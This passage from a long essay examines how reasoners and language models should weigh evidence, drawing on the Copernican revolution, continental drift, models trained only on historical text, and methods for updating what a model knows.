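| Give more credit to Copernican order (90:2:8) | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Find very distant stars plausible (parallax 0.5) | 11% | 60% | 30% |

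Whether Ptolemy's theory survives depends mostly on how far one trusts the telescope. Tycho's theory stays ahead of Copernicus's throughout, because both guarantee the observed phases of Venus. As Salmon points out, an observation that two theories both guarantee can never change which of them one should prefer. If the missing parallax has a probability of 0.1 under Copernicus's theory, that theory would need to start out more than ten times as probable as Tycho's to come out ahead.

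The result also depends on which theories are compared. Schombert (2021), in *Are We Entering a Paradigm Shift for Dark Matter?*, retells the story as astronomers teach it, "regardless of complete historical accuracy", with just two competing frameworks and telescope observations that refute one of them. If Tycho's theory is left out of the example, the phases alone raise the probability of Copernicus's theory to 85%.

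None of the three systems was right, since even Copernicus was wrong to build the orbits from circles. Salmon uses "catchall" for the hypothesis that nobody has yet proposed the true theory. He thinks we can't estimate how well the catchall predicts the evidence, so he compares only the theories that had been proposed. The 78% therefore means only that Tycho's system was the best of the three, and a sensible person in 1620 would have given that system a lower probability of being true.

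### How the moving Earth won

At first, the telescope strengthened the case against Copernicus. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) describes how the small telescopes of the time showed stars as little round discs, which seemed to confirm Tycho's objection. We now know that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through the telescope's opening, produced the discs. They were smaller than the star sizes Tycho had measured, but according to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), they still implied that every star was larger than the Earth's orbit.

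In 1651, the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed the dispute. *Of Mites and Men* (2018) reports that he found two arguments decisive, both against a moving Earth. One was the size of the stars. The other was that nobody had detected what we now call the Coriolis effect, the slight sideways drift that a rotating Earth should give a cannonball. The effect is real but was too small to detect then. So an informed, careful person could still reject Copernicus more than a century after 1543.

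Kepler had meanwhile replaced the circles with ellipses, which described the planets' paths far more accurately. Better planetary positions still couldn't show that the Earth moves, for the reason given earlier. But in 1619, Kepler published a law relating each planet's period to its distance from the Sun. The Earth fits this law exactly if it is counted as a planet, which would be a coincidence in Tycho's system.

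The star-size objection then failed. Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades star cluster and noticed that each star vanished instantly, whereas a disc of the supposed size would have faded gradually. By the early eighteenth century, Edmund Halley was calling the apparent size of stars an "Optick Fallacy".

Nobody had yet detected parallax, but its absence was now much weaker evidence against Copernicus, because distant stars no longer had to be gigantic. Changing the 0.1 in the example to 0.8 makes the shares 9%, 51% and 40%. Anyone who remembered only that the absence of parallax counted against Copernicus, and not why, would have missed this change. A reasoner needs to be able to reweigh old evidence when an assumption behind it fails.

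In 1687, Isaac Newton explained falling objects and planetary orbits with a single law of gravity. Under that law, the Earth and the Sun both circle their common centre of mass, which lies close to the Sun's centre because the Sun is so much heavier. Tycho's system had no comparable physics behind it. If Newton's success was fifty times as likely with a moving Earth as with a stationary one, the probability of the Copernican model rises from 40% to 97%. Salmon considers Tycho's system clearly the best available until Newton. By the eighteenth century, according to *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013), astronomers had accepted the Copernican model although they still hadn't observed the parallax it predicted.

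Direct evidence came in the late 1720s, when James Bradley looked for parallax and instead found the aberration of starlight. Just as rain seems to slant toward a person who is running, starlight seems to come from slightly further forward along the Earth's path. The Earth moves at about 30 km/s and light at 300,000 km/s, a ratio of one to ten thousand, which gives an angle of about 20 arcseconds (a third of an arcminute). If the Earth were stationary, all the stars would have to make matching yearly movements for no apparent reason.

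Friedrich Bessel finally measured a star's parallax in 1838, when very few astronomers still needed convincing that the Earth orbits the Sun. Over six months, the star shifted by about 0.6 arcseconds, nearly 100 times less than the smallest shift Tycho could have noticed. The star was about 90 times further away than the distance Tycho had found absurd.

### Judging a reasoner by the evidence it had

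A person could reason well in 1600 and still agree with the consensus that the Earth stood still. The planets' positions didn't favour Copernicus, the accepted physics counted against him, and he had no good answer to the objections about the stars. The few who followed him, mostly because they found the order of his system compelling, were right that the Earth moves. They could have been reasoning well too because, as Salmon notes, scientists who apply the same rule can reach different conclusions if they start from different judgements of plausibility. A theory that is probably false can also be worth working on, as Kepler's discovery of elliptical orbits shows.

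The better test is whether a reasoner changes their mind when decisive evidence appears. Anyone who knew about the phases of Venus and still defended Ptolemy's system in 1620 was reasoning badly, while switching to Tycho's system was good reasoning even though that system was also false. Becoming certain of Copernicus's system because of Venus alone was an overreaction, although a tester using today's answers would mark it correct.

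The useful date for testing whether a language model weighs the evidence or repeats the majority view is therefore just after 1610. In 1600, both kinds of model would give the same answer. A few years later, their answers should differ, because a small number of reports about Venus would contradict centuries of books based on Ptolemy. The number of those books adds little evidence, since most of them repeat the same system.

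The Vatican Observatory discusses a thought experiment by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, in which a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 gives answers that contradict Galileo because most of the text contradicts him. But doubting that the Earth moves was still defensible in 1633. Answers that still favored Ptolemy's system over Tycho's would be a clearer sign that the model had failed to account for new evidence.

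The surviving text is also a biased record of what astronomers thought. In February 1616, the Catholic Church declared the Copernican theory false because it contradicted scripture. This gave Catholic authors a reason to keep quiet whatever the astronomical evidence showed, so published opinion after that date probably understates the support for Copernicus.

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

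The best-known account of such episodes is that of the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They don't test the paradigm, and they ignore or explain away results that don't fit. If enough troublesome results build up, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a rival paradigm. In Kuhn's view, no rule sets how much each unsolved problem should count, so reason alone does not determine the choice.

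This account overlaps a good deal with the Bayesian one, though the two sound opposed. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says that scientists test a paradigm only against a rival, and he compares the process to natural selection among the alternatives that actually exist. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), a Bayesian treatment, likewise holds that evidence eliminates a theory when the theory predicts it poorly compared with its competitors.

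Kuhn objected that putting probabilities on theories seemed to require surveying every possible theory or test, and describing the evidence in terms that favour no theory. Salmon answers the objection about possible theories by comparing only the actual rivals. He also uses several of Kuhn's own criteria, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories, to help set the starting probabilities.

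The objection about describing the evidence is harder to answer. Salmon assumes that the rival camps share their background knowledge and admits that they may not. The star discs show why background knowledge matters. For decades, both Copernicans and their opponents recorded the width of a star as a plain measurement, although it depended on a false assumption about how light behaves. Someone who used those widths as data could have done all the arithmetic correctly and still given the wrong weight to the missing parallax.

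Kuhn's account fits this history only in part. The Stanford notes on Copernicus reject his suggestion that Ptolemy's system had become too cumbersome. Astronomers also seem to have dropped that system within about a decade of the telescope, largely because of what they saw through it. Accepting that the Earth moves took much longer and required a new physics, which is closer to what Kuhn describes.

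Kuhn also observed that scientists rewrite their textbooks after a revolution in a way that hides that it happened. The modern text used to train a model probably includes many explanations of why Copernicus was right and few of why Tycho had a strong case. If a tester asks the model what it would have believed in 1600, its answer may mostly reflect the textbook version.

### Continental drift

Geologists faced a different obstacle. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and to similar fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. But he had no workable mechanism, because the forces he suggested were far too weak to push a continent through the ocean floor. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea.

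Copernicus's theory predicted something that observers had failed to find, whereas Wegener's already explained a good many observations, but nobody could see how it could be true. In Bayesian terms, the lack of a mechanism is a reason to start with a low probability, but the fossils still count as evidence, particularly since the usual alternative, land bridges that had sunk into the ocean, also had physical problems.

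The decisive evidence for continental drift came in the 1950s and 1960s, when surveys of the sea floor found matching stripes of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. The stripes showed that new floor forms at the ridges and spreads outward. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that continents move, though they still disagreed about what drives them. For the Earth's motion, astronomers had the mechanism before the missing observation, and they accepted that the Earth moves more than a century before Bessel measured a star's parallax. A language model would therefore have been late to accept one of these theories if it always required a mechanism, as with continental drift, or always waited for the missing observation, as with the Earth's motion.

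## Rerunning past scientific changes with models trained on old text

A test of how a language model behaves while an error is still widely accepted would ideally use a model that has never read how the error was corrected. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) describes an imaginary model from 1633, the year Galileo went on trial, that would side against him.

They reason that a language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it can judge a claim only by how often the training text repeats it. Writing by Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbook authors would vastly outnumber writing by Copernicus, so the model would call Galileo's view delusional. It would sooner endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers. It also couldn't tell whether an unpopular idea was right.

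Felin and Holweg think the problem goes beyond language models. They argue that new knowledge requires beliefs that go beyond the current evidence, which they call data-belief asymmetry. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up on flight, and that a model built to do the same would have predicted failure.

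But an improbable idea can be worth working on, as Copernicus's was for Kepler. Someone who gave flight a 5% chance could still have thought it worth some years of experiments. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case where the unpopular belief turned out to be right. A model that regularly believed more than the evidence supported would probably be wrong much more often than right.

If the prediction is right, the model would do about as badly as most experts of its day. Most astronomers in 1633 also held that the Earth stands still, and Kelvin was wrong despite knowing more physics than almost anyone alive at the time. The Vatican Observatory draws a different conclusion from the argument, that people can discern new truths and AI systems can't.

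Felin and Holweg also doubt that language models can produce new knowledge at all, except by a random fluke. That now looks too strong, at least for mathematics. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, shares some of their scepticism but reports that AI systems have produced verified solutions to open research questions. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* likewise argues that models may yet generate new knowledge. (Felin and Holweg do say that they are describing the systems of their time and that later ones might reason as people do.)

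The 1633 example mixes up three abilities:

- **Inventing:** producing a theory that is absent from the training text.
- **Recognising:** picking out the better theory when it is set beside its rivals.
- **Revising:** changing confidence by the right amount when new evidence arrives.

Copernicus had published the idea of a moving Earth in 1543, so Galileo didn't need to invent it. The idea would also have appeared in the imagined model's training text, even if only rarely. The thought experiment therefore tests whether a model can recognise a better theory and revise its view, although most discussion of it is about whether a model could invent one.

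### A small model trained on geocentric astronomy

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tried something close to the thought experiment. He trained a model with 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by current standards. He first taught it general English from 2,851 Project Gutenberg texts, chosen to exclude works on astronomy and science, and removed passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. He then trained it on older astronomy, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *De Caelo* and Sacrobosco's medieval textbook, again filtering out later ideas.

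To see what the astronomy had changed, he gave the model the same 112 unfinished sentences before and after that stage. They were written in an old-fashioned style, and one was about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. He collected 15 continuations of each sentence and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label them.

| Label | General text only | After old astronomy |
|---|---|---|
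| Mentions a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| States outright that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Astronomical, with no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A model trained on geocentric astronomy occasionally generated statements that the Earth moves. One continuation contains the words "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", but the surrounding passage makes no sense. About 94% of all continuations were only partly coherent. De Bernardis doesn't claim that the model discovered anything.

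The model probably didn't get the idea of a moving Earth from the astronomy texts, since it mentioned the idea more often before it was trained on any. De Bernardis reasons that if his filters worked, the model must have recombined other patterns in the text. But the general collection included fairly recent books, and he grants that some indirect references may have slipped through the filters. The old astronomy is still a possible source, because Aristotle and Ptolemy both describe a moving Earth to reject it. A model can produce a Copernican sentence just by garbling such a passage.

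If Felin and Holweg are right, the model should have given more geocentric answers after the astronomy stage, but it gave fewer. It also hedged more, using phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" in 20.2% of continuations, up from 11.6%. The model had picked up the style of scholastic writing more than its conclusions. The drop in geocentric answers is only weak evidence against Felin and Holweg, because a model this small can hardly keep to a position from one sentence to the next.

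### A modern model fine-tuned on the same astronomy

De Bernardis then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with about seven billion parameters, on the same astronomy texts. He used QLoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This model's writing was much more coherent, but its original training data surely included modern astronomy, so its output about a moving Earth could not count as a discovery. The experiment instead shows how fine-tuning on a large amount of old text affects a model already trained on modern science.

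The judge now separately labelled the position taken on whether the Earth moves and the kind of explanation, which was "premodern" if it used machinery such as celestial spheres or epicycles. Each version of the model gave 560 answers.

| Share of answers | Before fine-tuning | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
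| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Geocentric, among premodern answers | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern answers | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

(The paper also gives 35.2% for the first figure, but 30.9% fits its other numbers better.)

Geocentric answers nearly doubled, but not because the premodern explanations had become more geocentric. About a quarter of those were geocentric before fine-tuning, and about a quarter were afterwards. There were simply twice as many of them. Almost no other answers were geocentric, so the total is roughly the product of two shares:

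- before: 0.309 × 0.243 ≈ 7.5%
- after 1,000 steps: 0.654 × 0.235 ≈ 15.4%

De Bernardis repeated the labelling with stricter definitions and found the same pattern. Premodern answers rose from about 23% to 56%, while the geocentric share of those answers was about 32% before and 33% after.

De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mostly changed which style of explanation the model used and largely didn't change the position it took within that style. This is right for geocentric answers but less convincing for heliocentric ones. Roughly 22 of 173 premodern answers had the Earth moving before fine-tuning, and 8 of 366 did afterwards, so their share fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Most of the difference went to answers with no clear position. The old text therefore did affect what the model said about the Earth, mainly by making it say less often that the Earth moves.

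The fine-tuned model still had modern knowledge. Asked to continue a sentence on why the Sun passes through the zodiac each year, it wrote, in period prose, that the Earth's motion is the cause. A modern model fine-tuned on old books will imitate a historical astronomer but sometimes give modern answers.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave geocentric answers to 13% of the astronomy prompts and to none of the general ones, even though modern text overwhelmingly puts the Sun at the centre. This bears on Felin and Holweg's claim that whatever the text repeats most "imprints itself" on a model's output as truth, because the old-fashioned wording was enough to bring out a minority view. Similarly, a model from 1633 would probably have continued a Copernican treatise in a Copernican way. That would not show good judgement either, since the model would only be matching the style of the text in front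 of it.

The model was given no evidence in either part of the experiment. It only had to finish sentences, and no prompt included an observation like the phases of Venus, which gave astronomers a reason to drop Ptolemy's system after 1610. The results are therefore slightly relevant to whether models can invent new ideas, but not to whether they revise their views in response to evidence.

### Showing a pre-1900 model the results that broke classical physics

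A developer named Hla came closer to testing revision with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model. It is a historical-text model (also called a vintage language model), which means Hla tried to train it only on text from before a chosen date.

Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes giving the model experimental results that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain and having it reason out why. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint blue light can do this where bright red light can't, which is hard to explain if light is simply a wave. The others include the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay.

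It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a modern language model scored its answers and training favoured the high-scoring ones. The card lists a score of 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, without explaining the scale, and identifies a later version as the best. Hla considers the successes partial and has doubts about them.

The modern judge is a serious problem because its scores reflect knowledge of the right answer. Suppose that before this training, the model suggests that light comes in separate packets once in 500 attempts. The judge rewards only that guess, and after enough rounds the model makes it half the time. The model has then learned the right theory from the scores, even though no training text stated it. A judge that favored the ether, the medium once thought to carry light waves, could have trained the same model to defend the ether.

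This training also rewards the model for finding fault with classical physics, so it may learn that the accepted theory is always wrong. Such a model would be bad at judging odd laboratory results, most of which come from mistakes. Hla could check for both problems by training on some of the puzzles and testing on others, and by including invented anomalies with ordinary explanations, such as a faulty thermometer.

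Some of the answers to these puzzles may also have been in the training text. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model includes some data from after 1900, though he built a separate line of models without it. The card for the model on which he based his physics work, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, states that the model was trained on physics texts from before 1905. By then, Max Planck had proposed that hot bodies emit energy in fixed amounts (1900), and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as one element turning into another (1902).

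Hla screened the documents for later physics. He rejected any that contained a word such as "photon" or "spacetime", five or more references to years after 1900, or three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum" and "radiation", together. A short account of Planck's idea in ordinary words could pass all three checks.

### talkie and TypewriterLM

Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1900 doesn't reliably avoid this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model playing an astronomer of 1609 might avoid mentioning the phases of Venus but still suggest observing Venus.

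Researchers have begun to build larger models trained on historical text. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which their announcement, *Introducing talkie*, describes as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also made a conversational version, using questions and answers extracted from reference works of the period (Willison, 2026).

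TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), is smaller but has an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century.

Both teams had to keep later facts out of the training data. Checking publication dates is not enough, because libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, editors add introductions, and scanning projects add notices. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, so some later text evidently got into its training data.

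Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to answer questions, because they usually have a modern model write the examples. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by accepting an answer only if every word in it came from the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "thou". For the first thousand examples, they used a modern model, Claude Opus, to write the questions and had people check them for later knowledge.

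They tested the cutoff by measuring how surprising each model found 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length of the description in bytes

Dividing surprise by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. The measured surprise rose for the historical-text models on events after their cutoffs, while it stayed comparatively level throughout for a modern Llama model. This suggests that the cutoffs generally hold, but it doesn't rule out that later text on one subject leaked into the training data. Testing whether a model could have invented a theory therefore requires checking for leaks about that theory specifically.

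Unlike a leak, which can make a model look like a discoverer when it isn't, poor scanning can hide what a capable kind of model could do. The software that turns page images into text makes mistakes, such as splitting "impossible" in two. Modern image-reading models make fewer mistakes, but talkie's developers avoided them because they can insert present-day facts into an old page. The cruder software probably does the most damage to equations and tables, which a physics test depends on.

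The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% |
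| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% |

Some of this gap arises because the questions assume modern science and modern English. Still, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. If such a model fails to rethink physics, that is weak evidence about what a larger model trained on the same text could do.

### Hassabis's relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Willison quotes talkie's developers citing this as one of the questions that models trained on historical text might answer.

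Zahavy, who works at the same company, argues that a language model could not. He follows Einstein's description of discovery, in which a thinker jumps from experience to basic assumptions and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly do the deducing but not the jump. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might well have explained the drift with Vulcan rather than curved space.

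This is an argument, not an experiment, and it depends on the evidence being scarce. It is much weaker for a case such as Venus in 1610, where the observations directly contradicted the accepted system. It also has little bearing on whether a model could recognise general relativity as the better theory once somebody had written it down.

The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, which Zahavy treats as the great insight behind general relativity. A model trained on all the physics up to 1911 would already have seen that idea. Most of what remained was a long search for the right equations, which Zahavy compares to work that AI systems already do. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came very close in 1913, then dropped the right approach for two years because they wrongly thought it contradicted Newton's theory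 where gravity is weak.

A tester who wants to see the jump should therefore end the training text before 1907. The text must include German, since Einstein and most of his correspondents wrote in it, but talkie and TypewriterLM were trained only on English. talkie's cutoff is also too late, as newspapers had been writing about relativity for a decade by then. The test's one great advantage is its clear pass mark, since the new equations must give Mercury's extra drift of 43 arcseconds per century.

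### Networks trained on orbits

Other researchers have trained networks on the movements of planets instead of text. Raban Iten, Tony Metger and colleagues (2020) built a network called SciNet and gave it simulated positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth. It had to compress these positions into a few internal numbers and predict later positions from those numbers alone. The researchers found that the internal numbers corresponded to the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

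That result is striking, but it depended partly on the set-up. The researchers required the internal numbers to change by a constant amount at each step, and they simulated circular orbits, for which the angles seen from the Sun change in exactly this way. SciNet found convenient variables, much as Copernicus did, but it did not find that the Earth moves, since the same angles are possible in Tycho's system, where the Earth is stationary. It also had not been trained on geocentric books, so it had no earlier theory to overcome.

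Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on many simulated orbits until it predicted planets' paths accurately, then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Zahavy cites the study as evidence that such models can fit the data while missing the structure behind it, as Ptolemy's system did.

### The missing experiment

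None of these studies presents new evidence to a model trained on old text and measures whether its confidence changes by a sensible amount. They also don't test whether such a model would choose a rising theory over its rivals. Hla's training comes closest, but it rewarded the model for reaching a particular conclusion.

There is too little text to try the case of 1610, which would otherwise be the natural choice. De Bernardis could not find enough premodern writing to teach even his tiny model English. Continental drift is more practical. The training text for talkie ends in 1930, eighteen years after Wegener's proposal and about three decades before surveys found the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Geologists had argued about drift in print by then, so the training text will include both sides.

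The tester should first check whether later text leaked into the training data. If talkie assigns a higher probability to a true sentence about plate tectonics than to an equally novel false one, its training data may already contain the answer. The tester then measures the probability the model assigns to the claim that continents have moved, using many rewordings of the claim.

The three abilities need separate conversations, with inventing first:

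1. **Inventing.** Describe the stripes in the vocabulary of 1930 and ask what could have produced them, without mentioning drift.
2. **Recognising.** Describe the stripes and offer several explanations without their authors' names. Repeat this for other disputes, including ones where the outsider was wrong, such as Percival Lowell's claim that Mars has canals. A model that always prefers the outsider will then do badly.
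3. **Revising.** Measure the model's confidence in drift before and after it reads one of the passages below.

| What the model reads | Sound response |
|---|---|
| A survey in which the stripes match across the ridge | A large move toward drift |
| The same survey with stripes that don't match | Little change, or a small move away |
| A survey of the same length on fish stocks | No change |
| A user's insistence that continents move | Little or no change |

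The second passage is the most useful control. Suppose the model's confidence in drift rises from 10% to 60% after the matching stripes, and from 10% to 55% after the stripes that don't match. Those are increases of 11.3 and 10.4 decibans, so the match itself accounts for less than 1 deciban and the model is mostly reacting to the subject.

The stripes mean little to a reader who doesn't know that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. Bernard Brunhes suggested this in 1906 and Motonori Matuyama in 1929, but few people accepted it in 1930. The tester should include the evidence for reversals in some runs and omit it from others. A careful reasoner would change its view much more in the runs that include it.

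The set should include more than one dispute, because a model could get a single one right by luck. It should also include false alarms from after 1930, such as the announcement of cold fusion in 1989. A sound model would rate cold fusion as somewhat more likely after the first report, then less likely after reports that other laboratories had failed to repeat the result.

If a model trained on old text fails, the cause could be the age of the text or the weakness of the model. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available modern model differs from a historical-text model only in its cutoff. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train a modern counterpart to talkie, of the same size and on the same amount of text, with scanning errors added. Testers could then give both models invented disputes that neither has read about. If the modern model also fails, the age of the text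 isn't the cause.

The same method could test Felin and Holweg's claim about frequency. A developcould train several smaller models on the old corpus and vary only how much of it supports Wegener, by deleting his supporters' articles in one version and copying them ten times in another. If the copies raise a model's confidence in drift more than the magnetic stripes do, frequency affects it more than evidence does, as Felin and Holweg expect. If models with very different starting confidence all move toward drift by a similar number of decibans after reading about matching stripes, and hardly move after reading about stripes that don't match, they must be doing more than counting repetitions.

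## Correcting what a model has learned

Old claims stay in training data because people rarely remove a text when its claims turn out to be wrong. Libraries keep the books, websites keep copying them and later authors keep citing them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a journal may correct or retract a paper after it has entered reviews, databases and training corpora. The model then sees the correction as one document alongside many that repeat the original claim.

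### How long the old texts outnumber the new

Suppose a training corpus contains 10,000 texts that support an old view. Researchers then abandon that view and publish 500 texts a year supporting a new one. The new texts would take 20 years to match the old ones in number, or 25 years if other authors still write 100 texts a year for the old view. A developer can shorten this time by giving the new texts more weight, for example by training the model on each one several times. The table gives the new view's share of the weighted total.

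| Years after the change | Equal weight | New texts count 4 times | New texts count 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 20 | 50% | 80% | 91% |

New texts should also have more effect if they state outright that the old view was wrong. If each one cancels an old text as well as supporting the new view, the two views have equal support after 10 years. This probably understates the effect, because the old texts don't address which view replaced the other, so they don't contradict even the first year's 500 new texts on that point.

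Recall rises roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so a model doesn't suddenly switch to a new view once as many texts support it as support the old one. With 500 texts supporting the new view, the model may be able to describe it when a user asks about it by name, but still give the old view in answer to an open question.

Using better sources may not help much. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models settled conflicts in their training data by how often each claim appeared, and other work in which models favored sources that looked trustworthy. They tested the second idea by rewriting their synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, but this didn't change how well the model learned the claim. Those documents all agreed with each other, though, so the test doesn't show what happens when a leading journal contradicts a hundred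 old textbooks.

Today's models describe geocentrism as a superseded theory because most of the text about it says that it was replaced. Modern textbooks, encyclopaedias and histories mention Ptolemy's system mainly to explain what replaced it, and they greatly outnumber the surviving works of his followers. What the models have learned is fairly robust, since even after De Bernardis fine-tuned a modern model on geocentric astronomy, only about 16% of its answers were geocentric. A claim overturned last year has no such histories yet. The texts for and against it look much the same, and most of the texts supporting it don't mention any disagreement.

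Small revisions may be harder to learn than large ones. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models gave outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a recommendation's strength or certainty had changed, but in only 3.0% of cases where guidance had been added. This difference is plausible, because a guideline that weakens "should" to "may" keeps nearly all of its old wording. However, the overall mix of errors did not differ reliably between kinds of change.

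Slocum and colleagues found that labelling training texts as false does surprisingly little to stop a model from learning their claims. They put a notice at the top of every training document stating that somebody had written it to make models believe something false. The model still came to believe the claim unless the claim was absurd, even though it easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked directly. A "retracted" banner on an old paper may therefore do little to stop training from strengthening a model's belief in the paper's claim.

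One kind of framing did work. A model trained on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend that the claim was true did not hold the claim once the instructions were removed, because the training had tied the claim to a particular setting. Histories of astronomy may similarly tie geocentrism to a setting by attributing it to people in the past.

### Retraining from the beginning

A developer has four main ways to change what a model knows without a document in front of it.

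| Method | Cost | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole of training again | Everything the model knows | Old texts still outnumber new ones |
| Continued training on new literature | Grows with the amount of literature | Every claim in the new texts | The model learns some claims wrongly and forgets others |
| Editing chosen weights | Often a few dozen training steps | One link between a subject and a property | Consequences don't follow |
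| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Thousands of generated texts and a training run per claim | One claim and much of what follows from it | Weak where the claim clashes with basic knowledge |

Full retraining is the only method that lets the developer change the original mix of texts. It is far too expensive for a single correction, so developers usually leave corrections for the next model. Retraining also doesn't guarantee a correction. In the example above, a model retrained five years after the change, with no special weighting, would still be trained on four texts supporting the old view for every one against it.

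The developer can also revise the texts before retraining. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes a system that compares a document with newer sources and lists the claims that should change, separately from the changes in wording, so an editor can review them. The experiments included revising English Wikipedia articles using editions in other languages. Correcting a page that many sites copy should improve the next training corpus more than publishing one new paper would, although existing copies will stay unchanged.

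Both remedies require someone to decide which texts are out of date. A developer who gives extra weight to the latest literature will speed up a model's uptake of passing fashions as much as its uptake of sound corrections.

### Continued training on new literature

In continued training, the developer trains a finished model further on papers published since its cutoff. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ScienceMeter*, measured how well this works for scientific claims. They sorted 15,444 papers from ten fields into groups of three. Each group had a paper from before the model's cutoff, a newer paper that cites it, and a still more recent paper standing in for future research. A language model wrote two claims for each paper, one supported by the paper and one not. Experts found that at least 80% of the claims strictly followed the writing rules.

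The researchers then tested the models in two ways. In one task, the model judged whether a paper supported a claim. In the other, it wrote a claim that the paper would support, given only the title or, for the future papers, only the subject. An answer counted as correct only if it was accurate and the model was confident in it. They defined three measures:

- **Preservation:** of the old claims the model got right before the update, the share it still gets right.
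- **Acquisition:** of the new claims it did not know before, the share it now gets right.
- **Projection:** of the future claims it did not know before, the share it now gets right, although it has not read the papers.

A model can fail on a claim in two ways. It may be unsure of the claim, which Wang and colleagues call loss, or confidently wrong about it, which they call distortion and consider worse.

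The study compared five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B. Three only trained the model, using the papers' abstracts and sometimes also questions and answers. A fourth put the new paper in the prompt, and the fifth combined this with training. The best results were 85.9% for preservation, 71.7% for acquisition and 37.7% for projection.

No method achieved all three. The published scores for computer science show that each of these figures is an average of whichever method did best in each test. Averaging each method's own scores over the two models and two tasks gives a less flattering result:

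| Method | Preservation | Acquisition | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new abstracts | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| Train on abstracts, then on questions | 83% | 46% | 22% |
| Train on questions first, then on abstracts | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| Put the new paper in the prompt | 56% | 66% | 36% |
| Train and put the paper in the prompt | 55% | 61% | 32% |
| Best method in each test | 86% | 72% | 38% |

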